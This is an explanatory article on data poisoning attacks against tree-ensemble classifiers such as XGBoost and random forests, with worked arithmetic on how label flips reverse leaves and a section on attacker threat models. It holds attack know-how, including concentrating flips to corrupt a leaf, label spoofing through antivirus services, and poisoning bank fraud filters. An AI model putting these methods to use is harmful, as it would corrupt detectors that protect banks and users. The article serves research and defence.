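# Data poisoning attacks on tree-ensemble classifiers: naive and targeted attacks, and how their effectiveness is compared

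## Tree ensembles and the kinds of poisoning attack

A tree ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Banks, network operators and antivirus companies use tree ensembles on tabular data, in which each row is one case (a card payment, a network connection, a software file) and each column holds one feature, such as an amount, a duration or a file size. The model learns from a training set of rows already labeled with the correct class. Data poisoning means altering that training set so that the model misclassifies inputs. Some attackers want to increase errors overall, while others want the model to misclassify inputs they choose but otherwise appear to work normally.

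### One tree, then many

A decision tree classifies a row by comparing its features with thresholds, one after another. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives an example with two features and two classes, +1 and −1. The first test is whether feature 1 is at most 10. The row (8, 6) passes and goes left, where the next test is whether feature 2 is at most 5. Since 6 is greater than 5, the row ends in a leaf (an end point of the tree) labelled −1. The row (12, 7) fails the first test, goes right and ends in a leaf labelled +1.

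Training consists of choosing the comparisons. The algorithm starts with all the training examples in one group, tries many candidate splits, and keeps the split that separates the classes best. A common yardstick is entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a share *p* of the group is positive, then

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 for a group of one class and 1 for an even mixture. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the two groups after it, weighted by their size. Take eleven examples, six positive and five negative, with an entropy of 0.99. A split that sends four positives and one negative to the left, and two positives and four negatives to the right, has a gain of 0.16. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group until no split gains anything or the tree reaches a depth limit, and each leaf takes the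 majority label of the examples in it.

Relabeling one of the four positives on the left as negative reduces the gain of that same split from 0.16 to 0.05. Another split may now have the highest gain and be chosen instead, which also changes everything below it in the tree. The effect is exaggerated here because there are only eleven examples. Near the top of a real tree, one label among thousands rarely changes which split is chosen, but flipped labels still affect the tree by changing the gains.

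Single trees tend to do poorly on large and complicated data, so practitioners combine them. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random part of the rows and features, then takes a majority vote or averages the trees' probabilities. With majority voting, if 70 of 100 trees classify a payment as fraud, the forest does too.

Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, each one to reduce the errors that the earlier ones left. Its trees hold numbers in their leaves, where a single classification tree holds labels, and the prediction for a row *x* is a sum of those numbers, which the logistic function turns into a probability:

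$$F(x)=b+\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x),\qquad p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}.$$

Here *b* is a starting score, *M* is the number of trees, and *f<sub>m</sub>(x)* is the value in the leaf that *x* reaches in tree *m*. Training sets each leaf's value according to the errors that remain for the training examples in that leaf. If the starting score is 0 and three trees contribute 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the probability of the positive class is about 0.71. The "gradient" in the name is the slope of the training error with respect to the current prediction, and it determines the direction in which each new tree corrects that prediction.

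*XGBoost* (2016) describes the tree-ensemble implementation of that name (LightGBM is another) and reports that every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used it. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared extensively tuned tree models and neural networks, and found that the tree models performed better on medium-sized datasets, even without accounting for their faster training.

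Trees have since lost that lead on at least one benchmark. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that is trained in advance and takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives one of them, TabICL, a score of 0.888 on 24 classification data sets, against 0.862 for XGBoost, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.001 to 0.048, barely excludes zero. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025) lists advantages of trees besides accuracy: quick training, direct handling of categories, tolerance of missing values, and decisions that a person can follow more easily. Trees may also help put the newer models into use. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) describes distilling tabular foundation models into gradient-boosted trees that run on ordinary processors, by training the trees to reproduce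 the larger models' outputs.

### Four measures of performance

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. On tables where one class is rare it can hide a great deal. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, and a model flags 25 payments, of which 15 really are frauds. Its accuracy is 98.5%. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are frauds, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

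$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},$$

which comes to 0.67.

Now suppose that poisoning makes the model miss ten more of the frauds. Recall falls from 75% to 25% and F1 from 0.67 to 0.29. Accuracy falls by only one point, to 97.5%, so a reader who looked only at accuracy would conclude that little had changed. A model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 98%.

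All four measures average over a test set, so they suit attacks that do widespread damage. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that monitoring such measures will usually expose those attacks. An attack on a single payment can leave all four unchanged. It is better measured by the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted.

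### Poisoning and evasion

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. People often confuse it with evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to the trained model. For example, a fraudster evades a bank's fraud filter by splitting one large payment into several small ones, but poisons it by getting last month's frauds recorded as legitimate before the bank retrains the filter.

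Tree ensembles are vulnerable to both evasion and poisoning. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which treats the two separately, found that evasion affected XGBoost as well as two tabular foundation models. A result for one kind of attack doesn't measure the effect of the other, because poisoning requires access to the training data, while evasion requires access to the inputs given to the trained model. A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning that requires both. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data and later adds it to the inputs they want the model to misclassify. Tampering with a trained model's parameters is a separate kind of attack, which NIST calls model poisoning.

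### Goal, method and action

Writers on poisoning use the word "targeted" for several things. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, use it both for a goal, causing errors on specific inputs, and for a method, a label-flipping strategy that uses clustering to pick out the most influential training examples. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object that attacks on particular inputs are also confused with attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, and they distinguish the two as "attack specificity" and "error specificity". It helps to describe an attack's goal, method and action separately, without inferring one from another.

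An untargeted attack is meant to lower performance on inputs in general. A targeted attack is meant to cause errors on chosen inputs while the model classifies the rest as before. The chosen inputs may be a single record, a group of records with features in common, or every input that carries a trigger. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* found that flipped labels mainly lowered overall accuracy, whereas a backdoor could strongly redirect predictions with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The paper tested models that take their training rows as context, so its results don't establish how large either effect is on tree ensembles.

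Poisoning attacks also differ in how the attacker produces the corrupted examples. In naive poisoning, the attacker corrupts examples without estimating their effect on the model or aiming at particular inputs. The standard case is flipping labels at random. In optimised poisoning, the attacker chooses or makes examples by their estimated effect. Biggio and Roli describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training on the poisoned data, and the outer problem is to find the poisoned data that make the resulting model perform worst on held-out clean examples. The search takes a lot of computation because, in principle, every trial requires training the model again. Influence functions avoid this retraining by using first and second derivatives of the model's error to estimate how much one training example matters. Van, Carey and Wu (2023) use them in *HINT* to defend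 image classifiers.

Optimisation should help an attacker, but how much it helps has to be measured. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports earlier work in which random flips could fall far short of the best set of flips. The same earlier work found that identifying the best set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known, so practical attacks use approximations.

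By action is meant what physically happens to the data:

- In a label flip, an existing example gets a wrong label and keeps its features.
- The attacker may instead change an existing example's features, and often leaves the label as it was.
- Injection adds new examples, with labels that may be right or wrong.

Flipping 100 labels in a set of 10,000 replaces 100 correct examples with incorrect ones, whereas injecting 100 examples enlarges the set to 10,100 and keeps all the original examples. This difference matters when measuring an attack's effect. An attacker might also influence which genuine, correctly labelled rows enter the data, which is a borderline case of poisoning. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tried one version of this on two network-traffic data sets, favouring rows close to the opposite class, and found no systematic harm with up to 20% of the rows chosen that way.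 The paper limits this finding to the one selection strategy it tested.

### A spam filter as a test of the terms

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's most informative words. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends emails that contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the filter trains on these emails as spam, it raises the spam score of every word in them and starts to send ordinary mail to the spam folder.

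Nelson and colleagues derive this attack as an optimum, although it looks crude. One word's score does not depend on another's, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. Adding a word to the attack email therefore never hurts the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's next message does best to include every possible word, and a dictionary is the practical approximation. The attack is therefore both optimised and untargeted, and it involves no false labels because the attack emails really are spam.

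With 101 such emails in the training set of 10,000, or about 1%, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack because the emails are enormous. At about 2% of the messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. The attack harmed the classification of legitimate mail but had only a marginal effect on the classification of spam. "Untargeted" here means only that the attack singles out no particular message, so it can still harm one class more than the other.

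The same reasoning applies to a targeted attack, in which the attacker knows something about the message to be blocked, such as a competitor's bid. The best attack email then needs to contain only the words of that message. In tests with 300 attack emails and a clean inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

A naive attack can be aimed at one class. Calzavara and colleagues mention an attacker who sets up a mailbox and reports spam as legitimate. If the attacker picks the messages at random, the attack is naive, because the attacker hasn't estimated any effect on the model or chosen a particular message to let through. But the false labels all still push the classifier towards accepting spam. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly degraded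 detection.

### The same attacks under other names

Most surveys since 2022 equate "availability" with untargeted attacks and "integrity" with targeted ones. For Nelson and colleagues, however, an availability violation meant that legitimate mail was blocked, an integrity violation meant that spam got through, and either could be targeted or indiscriminate. Their attack on the competitor's bid is therefore a "targeted availability" attack, which is a contradiction under the later definitions.

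| Term | Other names | What to check when reading |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | Indiscriminate, availability or sample-generic attack | Whether "availability" has its older meaning of false positives |
| Targeted attack | Integrity or sample-specific attack | Whether "targeted" refers to the inputs, the wrong label or the choice of training examples |
| Backdoor attack | Trojan attack | Whether the paper counts it among targeted attacks or separately |
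| Naive poisoning | Random or heuristic attack | Zhao and colleagues also class simple backdoors as heuristic |
| Optimised poisoning | Bilevel, gradient-based or influence-based attack | Which goal the optimisation serves |
| Label flip | Label modification | Whether the examples already existed or the attacker added them |
| Changed features, label kept | Clean-label attack, input modification | Whether the label is still true of the altered example |
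| Injection | Insertion, adding poisoning points | Whether the word also covers changes to existing examples |

Results in the label-flip row are the hardest to compare. Biggio and Roli use "random label flips" for new points injected with wrong labels, and NIST also describes label flipping as inserting examples. A curve for 10% "label flipping" may therefore refer to changed labels on existing points in one paper and to added points in another.

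### Why gradient-based attacks stop at trees

Many optimised attacks come from work on neural networks and other smooth models, and they use gradients. They compute how a tiny change to a training example would alter the trained model's errors, then move the example in the direction that raises those errors fastest. A tree is a step function whose output stays flat until a value crosses a threshold and then jumps, so there is no gradient to follow. Calzavara and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore needs either an algorithm built for trees or one that treats the model as a black box.

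## How corrupted examples change a boosted model

A tree gives an attacker no gradient to follow, but gradient boosting uses gradients to build each new tree, and those gradients depend directly on the labels. For a small group of examples, one can therefore work out by hand how a wrong label changes the next tree. Finding the effect on a whole model requires experiments, because the splits in hundreds of trees may all change.

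### What one label adds to a leaf

Boosted classifiers with two classes usually minimise the logistic loss. For an example with label *y* (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and current predicted probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p* if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is 0. Its first and second derivatives with respect to the score *F* are

$$g=p-y,\qquad h=p(1-p).$$

The gradient *g* is the current signed error. The second derivative *h* is the rate at which that error changes with the score. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident.

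XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* derives the value of a leaf from these two numbers. The derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic in the leaf's value *w*, adds a penalty of ½λ*w*² against large values, and solves for the minimum:

$$w=-\frac{\sum g}{\sum h+\lambda}.$$

The sums run over the training examples in the leaf. Flipping a positive label to negative doesn't change *p* or *h*, but it raises that example's *g* by 1. So each flip lowers the leaf's value by 1/(Σ*h* + λ), whichever example in the leaf the attacker picks.

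In a leaf of 20 positive examples with *p* = 0.5 and λ = 1, each example has *g* = −0.5 and *h* = 0.25. The sums are −10 and 5, so the leaf's value is 10/(5 + 1), or 1.67. Each label flipped to negative lowers this value by 1/6. The value is 1.0 after 4 flips and zero after 10. After 11 it is −0.17, so the tree moves every input that reaches this leaf towards the wrong class.

Injecting examples into the same leaf is less effective than flipping labels. Each new negative example adds 0.5 to the sum of gradients but leaves the 20 correct examples in place, so it takes 21 injected examples to turn the leaf's value negative, compared with 11 flips.

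Leaves that already hold both classes take fewer label flips to reverse. A leaf with 12 positives and 8 negatives has a value of 0.33, and flipping three of the positives makes it negative. In general, the attacker has to flip just over half the difference between the two class counts, so the leaves closest to an even mixture reverse first.

The starting point of *p* = 0.5 is an assumption, and current versions of XGBoost estimate the starting score from the data by default. If only 2% of the rows are positive, *p* starts near 0.02, and the leaf's value in the first tree stays positive even after 19 flips. Later trees still correct the prediction until it matches the share of positive labels in the leaf, so the lower starting point doesn't protect the leaf in the long run. After 11 flips, that share is 45% (9 of 20) regardless of the starting point.

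### Concentrated and scattered flips

Suppose that 1,000 training examples fill 50 such leaves. If 11 flips, or 1.1% of the data, all fall in one leaf, they reverse its sign. The tree then gives the wrong sign to every future input that lands there, about 2% of inputs if future data resemble the training data. If the same 11 flips are scattered across the training data, they average 0.22 per leaf and lower the average leaf's value from 1.67 by about 0.04, and no leaf comes close to changing sign. This is the basic reason placement matters, and it follows from the leaf formula alone.

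The chance that 11 random flips all fall in the same leaf is less than one in a billion billion. Random flipping starts to reverse leaves only when the flip rate is high or the leaves are small. The table gives the chance that most labels in a single-class leaf end up wrong when each label flips independently.

| Flip rate | Leaf of 5 examples | Leaf of 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
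| 20% | 5.8% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 16% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 32% | 13% |

With leaves of 20 examples, a model's decisions should barely change at low corruption rates and get worse quickly as the rate approaches one half. Real leaves vary in size and purity, so the actual curve has to be measured. Choosing which examples to corrupt does help the attacker in experiments. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* that flipping the labels of examples with a high estimated influence raised the loss more than flipping the labels of random ones.

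When there are more than two classes, the effect of a wrong label also depends on which class it names. Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, compared two kinds of random error in XGBoost's training labels. "Symmetric" noise changes a label to any of the other classes with equal probability, while "pair" noise favours confusion between particular pairs of classes. With seven classes and 30% of labels wrong, the true class keeps 70% of the labels in a typical leaf. Symmetric noise gives each of the other six classes 5%, while pair noise that puts every error in one class gives that class 30%. Consistent with this, on Dry Bean, a table of 13,611 beans in seven classes, accuracy on clean test data fell much faster during training under pair noise than under symmetric noise.

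Eisenbürger and colleagues conclude that boosted trees are naturally robust to label noise, especially symmetric noise, which spreads wrong labels evenly across the other classes. That added robustness doesn't help a two-class fraud or malware detector, because every flipped label goes to the same wrong class.

### What the following trees do

The leaf with 4 flips has a value of 1.0. Boosting multiplies this by a learning rate, 0.3 by default in XGBoost, before adding it to the score, so the score rises from 0 to 0.3 and *p* from 0.5 to 0.574. In the next round, each mislabelled example has a gradient of 0.574 and each correctly labelled one a gradient of −0.426, so each wrong label now counts for about a third more than each right one.

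Now suppose that no split can separate the four from the sixteen, for instance because their recorded features are identical. All 20 then share a leaf in every tree, and the formula gives the whole course of training:

| Trees trained | *p* | Gradient, mislabelled | Gradient, correct | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.574 | −0.426 | 1.3 |
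| 3 | 0.670 | 0.670 | −0.330 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.780 | −0.220 | 3.5 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.800 | −0.200 | 4.0 |

Training settles at *p* = 0.8, the share of positive labels, because the gradients from the 4 negative labels (4 × 0.8) and the 16 positive labels (16 × 0.2) cancel there. λ affects only how fast training reaches that point. Without the flips, *p* would have kept rising towards 1.

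The decision is still correct at the usual threshold of 0.5, so the attack doesn't change accuracy. But the probability is wrong, and some systems act on it. For example, a bank that automatically blocks payments only above a 90% probability of fraud would stop blocking this group.

The gap between the gradients of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples also widens in real data. In a test by Eisenbürger and colleagues on Covertype, a table of 581,012 records with seven classes, mislabelled examples had gradients about 1.5 times as large as clean ones by the tenth round, compared with 3.5 times in the worked leaf example. Much of the difference is probably because real tables also contain correctly labelled examples that are hard to classify.

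### When a later tree isolates the wrong labels

Usually some split can separate the mislabelled examples, at least in part. XGBoost scores a candidate split by how much it reduces the approximate loss:

$$\text{Gain}=\tfrac12\,(S_{\text{left}}+S_{\text{right}}-S_{\text{both}})-\gamma,\qquad S=\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}.$$

*G* and *H* are the sums of *g* and *h*, taken separately over the examples to the left of the split, those to the right, and both together. γ is a fixed penalty for adding a leaf, zero by default. In the clean leaf of 20, with *p* = 0.5, separating any four examples from the other sixteen has a gain of −0.93, so the algorithm would leave the group whole. If those four carry flipped labels, the gain is 4.4, so the algorithm would favor a split that the clean data did not support.

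The same split still has a gain of 4.3 after one tree and 4.6 at the 80% limit, so later trees can make it for as long as the examples share a leaf. Suppose the second tree does so, with XGBoost's minimum leaf weight (described below) switched off. The four mislabelled examples get a leaf value of −1.16 and the sixteen correct ones get 1.39. At a learning rate of 0.3, the mislabelled group's score drops from 0.3 to −0.05 and its probability to 0.488, while the correct group's probability rises to 0.67. This one tree therefore changes the predicted class of the four mislabelled examples to the wrong one. The fit to the training labels improves for all 20 examples, but any new input that lands in the region around the four gets the wrong class.

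The harm depends on how many future inputs fall in the affected region. Four neighbouring mislabelled records may cover a region where real inputs arrive every day. If the trees isolate a single mislabelled record, the region around it may be so small that no future input falls there.

Researchers disagree about how badly corrupted examples affect boosting. *ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes boosting's focus on large gradients as a key flaw, and shows the decision boundary of a standard boosted model fragmenting as the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 30%. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) also starts from the expectation that boosting will generally be susceptible.

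Eisenbürger and colleagues trained XGBoost on the Dry Bean dataset for 100 rounds with 10% of the labels wrong, and checked round by round what the model predicted for the mislabelled examples. In the early rounds it mostly predicted their true class. It then predicted the wrong label more often, and the two predictions became equally common after about 60 rounds under pair noise and about 95 under symmetric noise.

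The two views are compatible because they describe different stages of training. A broad pattern shared by thousands of examples has large gradient sums and yields the biggest gains, so the first trees capture it. Later trees split off small pockets of exceptions, once the broad pattern has little error left to remove. The figures of 60 and 95 rounds come from single runs with randomly placed errors. The model would probably learn the flips sooner if an attacker concentrated them in one separable region.

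A wrong label and a rare but genuine case both keep producing large errors, so gradients alone don't distinguish them. Su and colleagues propose using the history of each example's gradient signs, on the idea that wrong labels produce erratic sequences. They exclude adversarial labels from this claim because structured corruption produces stable sequences, much like a genuine hard case. A test of this kind would also need a loss other than the logistic loss, under which the gradient *p* − *y* is positive in every round for an example labelled 0 and negative in every round for one labelled 1, whether or not the label is correct.

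### When the splits themselves change

All the arithmetic so far holds the grouping of the examples fixed, or changes one split at a time. Brophy and colleagues use the same simplification in BoostIn, a method that estimates how much each training example affects a given prediction. With the splits fixed, giving slightly more weight to example *i* changes its leaf's value at the rate

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial \omega_i}=-\frac{g_i+h_i w}{\sum h+\lambda},$$

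where ω<sub>i</sub> is the weight of that example. In the leaf with 4 flips, this is −0.125 for a mislabelled example and +0.042 for a correct one, so a wrong label has three times the influence of a right one even in the first tree. BoostIn adds up such effects over the ensemble, counting a training example only in the trees where it shares a leaf with the input in question.

A real flip has effects that this sum leaves out. It changes the predictions for every other example in its leaf, which changes their gradients in the next round, and those examples then spread the change to other leaves. Brophy and colleagues call this the cascade effect. The flip may also change which splits the algorithm chooses. This is more likely deeper in the tree because, as Calzavara and colleagues point out, lower nodes contain fewer examples, so each label has more influence on the split.

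Brophy and colleagues tested how much the tree structure matters by removing one training example at a time and retraining. Removing the single most influential example often changed the trees enough to sharply increase the loss on the input under study. Removing the top two together had, on average, less effect than removing only the top one. These effects don't add up, so a sum over fixed leaves can't predict them. Yet estimates that ignored structural changes identified influential groups of examples better than the exact one-at-a-time measurements did. The leaf formula is therefore a fair guide to which examples matter together, but measuring the effect of a given set of flips requires retraining.

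### Settings that change the sensitivity to wrong labels

Several training settings affect how easily a boosted model learns wrong labels. The formulas give the direction of most of these effects, but measuring their size on a real tabular dataset requires an experiment that varies one setting at a time.

**Depth.** A tree needs two thresholds on a feature to isolate a pocket of flipped labels in the middle of that feature's range. XGBoost's default depth of 6 therefore allows one branch to bound a pocket on both sides in three features. A model made of single-split trees can't isolate a combination of features, however many trees it adds together, because each tree contributes the effect of only one feature. As *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) describes, LightGBM instead splits the leaf that gives the largest gain, so some branches grow deeper than others. A deep branch is likely to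 form around a pocket of flipped labels when splitting there gives a high gain.

**Minimum leaf weight.** XGBoost rejects a split if the sum of *h* in either new leaf would be less than a minimum, 1 by default. At *p* = 0.5, four examples just reach this minimum, so the first tree can isolate the four flips. In the second tree their sum is 0.98, so XGBoost rejects the split. A leaf needs at least 7 examples at *p* = 0.8 and 22 at *p* = 0.95, so the minimum protects best against small pockets in regions where the model is already confident.

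The penalty λ shrinks the values of small leaves far more than those of large ones. Raising it from 0 to 1 cuts the value of a leaf that holds one mislabelled example by 80%, from −2 to −0.4, but cuts the value of the clean 20-example leaf by only 17%. λ cannot correct the sign of a leaf where most labels are wrong, because the gradients determine the sign and λ appears only in the denominator. A γ above 4.4 would stop the first tree from isolating the four flipped examples, but it would also stop it from isolating four genuine exceptions with the same gradients.

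**Learning rate.** A lower learning rate slows the learning of right and wrong labels alike. After the first tree, the predicted probability in the leaf with 4 flips is 0.525 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.574 at a rate of 0.3, but it approaches 0.8 at either rate as more trees are added. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* advises training more rounds whenever the rate is lowered, and the extra rounds let the model learn the wrong labels anyway.

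**Early stopping** ends training once the loss on held-out data stops improving, ideally after the model has learned the broad pattern and before it learns the exceptions. Eisenbürger and colleagues recommend it based on their round-by-round results. With 30% pair noise on the Adult income data, their early-stopped model still classified 86% of clean test records correctly. Early stopping is weaker against concentrated flips if the held-out rows come from the same poisoned table. A pocket of flipped labels then appears in both the training and held-out data, so learning it lowers the held-out loss and training continues. Scattered flips don't have this effect, because one wrong label in the training data doesn't help predict the held-out labels.

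XGBoost can train each tree on a random sample of the rows, which its tuning notes recommend to make training "robust to noise". If each tree uses half the rows, a lone mislabelled example is missing from about half the trees, and those trees treat its region like the surrounding area. Row sampling helps much less against a concentrated group of mislabelled examples. The leaf with 4 flips would contain about 10 sampled rows, about 2 of them mislabelled, which is the same 20% as before.

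Some sampling methods favour rows with large gradients. One option in XGBoost picks rows in proportion to √(*g*² + λ*h*²). In the worked leaf at its 80% limit, a mislabelled example would be about 3.2 times as likely as a correct one to enter the next tree. A related method in LightGBM keeps the rows with large gradients and samples from the rest. Both libraries reweight the sampled rows to compensate, so it isn't clear from the formula whether sampling mislabelled rows more often increases the damage.

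### Why a forest reacts differently

A random forest trains its trees independently, so a mislabelled example never gains weight from round to round, and adding more trees doesn't give the forest more chances to learn it. Each tree typically trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains any given example about 63% of the time. Trees that didn't see the mislabelled example offset some of the votes from trees that learned it. The trees also split in different places, so the example affects a different region in each tree.

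Suppose again that 20 examples, 4 of them with flipped labels, always share a leaf. A forest that averages probabilities gives the correct class a probability of about 80%, the same as the boosted model in the limit. In a forest that counts votes, more than 99% of the trees still vote for the correct class, because random sampling rarely gives the flipped labels a majority.

With 11 flips, about 59% of the trees have a majority of wrong labels in that leaf, 16% have a tie, and only 25% vote correctly, so the forest predicts the wrong class. Averaging removes errors that differ between trees, but most of the trees share these errors. Eisenbürger and colleagues similarly caution that methods such as bagging, the random resampling that forests use, are often robust only to simple patterns of noise.

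## Fixing the attacker's access, knowledge and budget

In the worked examples, 11 label flips reversed a leaf of 20 rows because all 11 fell inside it. To do that on purpose, an attacker would need access to those labels and a fair idea of which rows the trees would group together. If an experiment assumes both without stating them, its results may describe an attack that no real attacker could carry out. The experimenter should write down the threat model, which consists of the attacker's goal, powers and budget, before running the first attack.

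Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, reviewed 50 studies of attacks and defences in industrial networks and found that researchers test defences under simplified threat models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) leaves partial attacker knowledge, unbalanced classes and control over only part of the training pipeline to future work. For language models, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) questions whether attackers could reach the training data at all, given how closely developers filter and guard it.

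### What the attacker can change

Calzavara and colleagues assume an attacker who has complete knowledge of the data and the training process and can flip any labels in the training set, up to a fixed number. They chose this case to be pessimistic. Real ways to tamper with a training set are more limited, and most produce false labels in only one direction.

An attacker can corrupt training labels through antivirus software. Developers of Android malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 antivirus engines, and count an app as malicious once enough engines flag it. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can exploit this by adding a known malicious artefact to a legitimate app without making the app do anything harmful. Engines flagged all 160 altered apps that the researchers uploaded,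 with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each app. No engine flagged any of the 20,284 control apps, which the researchers had repackaged without the artefact.

In what Lan and colleagues call label spoofing, the attacker never edits the training set directly, but can change a label from "benign" to "malicious", though not the reverse. The attacker changes a part of the app that the detectors' feature extractors don't use, so only the label in the app's row changes.

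To avoid polluting public data, the researchers simulated the poisoning by flipping the labels of benign apps already in their training set. A real attacker would upload an altered copy of an app, and the original might stay in the data with its correct label, in which case the attack would be an injection. Since an injected row affects a leaf less than a flipped one, the simulation may overstate the damage per app.

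In bank fraud detection, the attacker cannot edit the labels because the bank assigns them, as Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. But if the fraud filter misses a fraudulent transfer, the bank treats it as legitimate and trains the next model on it. The attacker therefore has to evade the current model to poison the next one. The attacker also has limited control over the features, because they choose the amount, recipient and time of a transfer, while the filter uses features that the bank computes from the customer's history. An experiment that edits those computed features directly may create rows that no sequence of transfers could produce.

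Systems that learn from user reports give the attacker more direct control of labels. Besides the false spam reports described earlier, Calzavara and colleagues mention product ratings, where an attacker can give low scores to chosen products. *WAPP* (2026) covers web firewalls that learn from live traffic which requests to accept, so anyone who can send a request can try to add a training row.

Some attackers can't add rows. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) studies a model that predicts which software vulnerabilities hackers will exploit, partly from Twitter posts. An attacker can change some of a vulnerability's features by posting about it, but can't add vulnerabilities to the official databases or alter what they record.

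For each of these routes, the threat model should specify whether the attacker can change labels, change features or add rows, and in which classes, because "corrupt 5% of the data" can describe attackers with very different powers.

### What the attacker knows

Access and knowledge are distinct, so *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists them separately. An attacker may know every row of a public data set but be unable to change any of them. A fraudster may get rows into a bank's data without seeing the rest.

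An attacker's knowledge is usually labelled white-box, grey-box or black-box. Zhao and colleagues define a white-box attacker as knowing the model and the training data in full, a grey-box attacker as knowing some of this, and a black-box attacker as having no direct access to the model or the data. Suciu and colleagues found these labels too coarse. In one earlier paper, a "black-box" attacker knew every feature the model used, while in another the attacker knew only the raw data. Their FAIL framework replaces the single label with four entries: Features, Algorithm, Instances and Leverage. The last column below shows how one might fill them in for a fraudster facing a bank's filter.

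| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features the attacker knows, and whether they know the exact values | Knows amount, recipient and time, but not the features the bank computes from them |
| Algorithm | Whether the attacker knows the learning algorithm and its settings | Guesses boosted trees, but doesn't know their depth or learning rate |
| Instances | How much of the training set the attacker knows, or what similar data they hold | Has seen the past transfers of a few victims |
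| Leverage | Which features the attacker can change, and with what side effects | Can choose the details of a transfer, which also alter the customer's history |

Leverage covers only features, because Suciu and colleagues assume that someone else assigns the labels. A label-flipping attacker has no leverage in this sense but may still do great damage. An experiment with label flips therefore needs a fifth entry listing which labels the attacker can change and in which direction.

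An attacker with partial knowledge plans the attack on a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for the victim's. Suciu and colleagues measured how far such an attacker can misjudge the result, using a targeted attack on a linear malware detector that adds correctly labelled apps resembling the target. With full knowledge, 50% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker knew 60% of the features, 77% of the attacks succeeded on the surrogate but only 12% on the real detector. With 20% of the features, the figures were 79% and 3%.

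Other gaps in knowledge hindered the attacker less. When the attacker didn't know the detector's exact settings, 35% of attacks still worked. The success rate was 27% when the attacker had only about a tenth of the training apps, and 21% when it had the same number of similar apps from outside the training set. Hiding the features protected this detector much better than hiding its settings, but the ranking may differ for trees, which can ignore most features and depend heavily on a few. Either way, the experimenter should count successes on the victim's model, never on the surrogate.

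Suciu and colleagues also attacked a tree ensemble, a random forest that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attacker could alter some features of up to 50 organisations, about 4% of the training set. The attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker had limited leverage over the features that track malicious activity, and 63% of the time with more leverage. The paper's overall figure for this model is 34%, midway between the two, so it doesn't reflect either attacker's success rate.

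The attacker's knowledge made a large difference in banking too. Paladini and colleagues simulated attacks on two real sets of bank transactions with synthetic frauds added. Attackers with full knowledge went unnoticed and stole up to a million euros from thirty victims. When attackers had partial or no knowledge, the filters detected the attacks 55% to 91% of the time, though often only after large losses.

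### Which data the attacker may use to score an attack

To optimise an attack, the attacker needs labelled data to measure how much harm each candidate corruption does. Bitton and colleagues treat access to validation data as a separate capability, and the threat model should state whether the attacker has it. An attacker without it must measure the harm on similar data or on the part of the training set they know.

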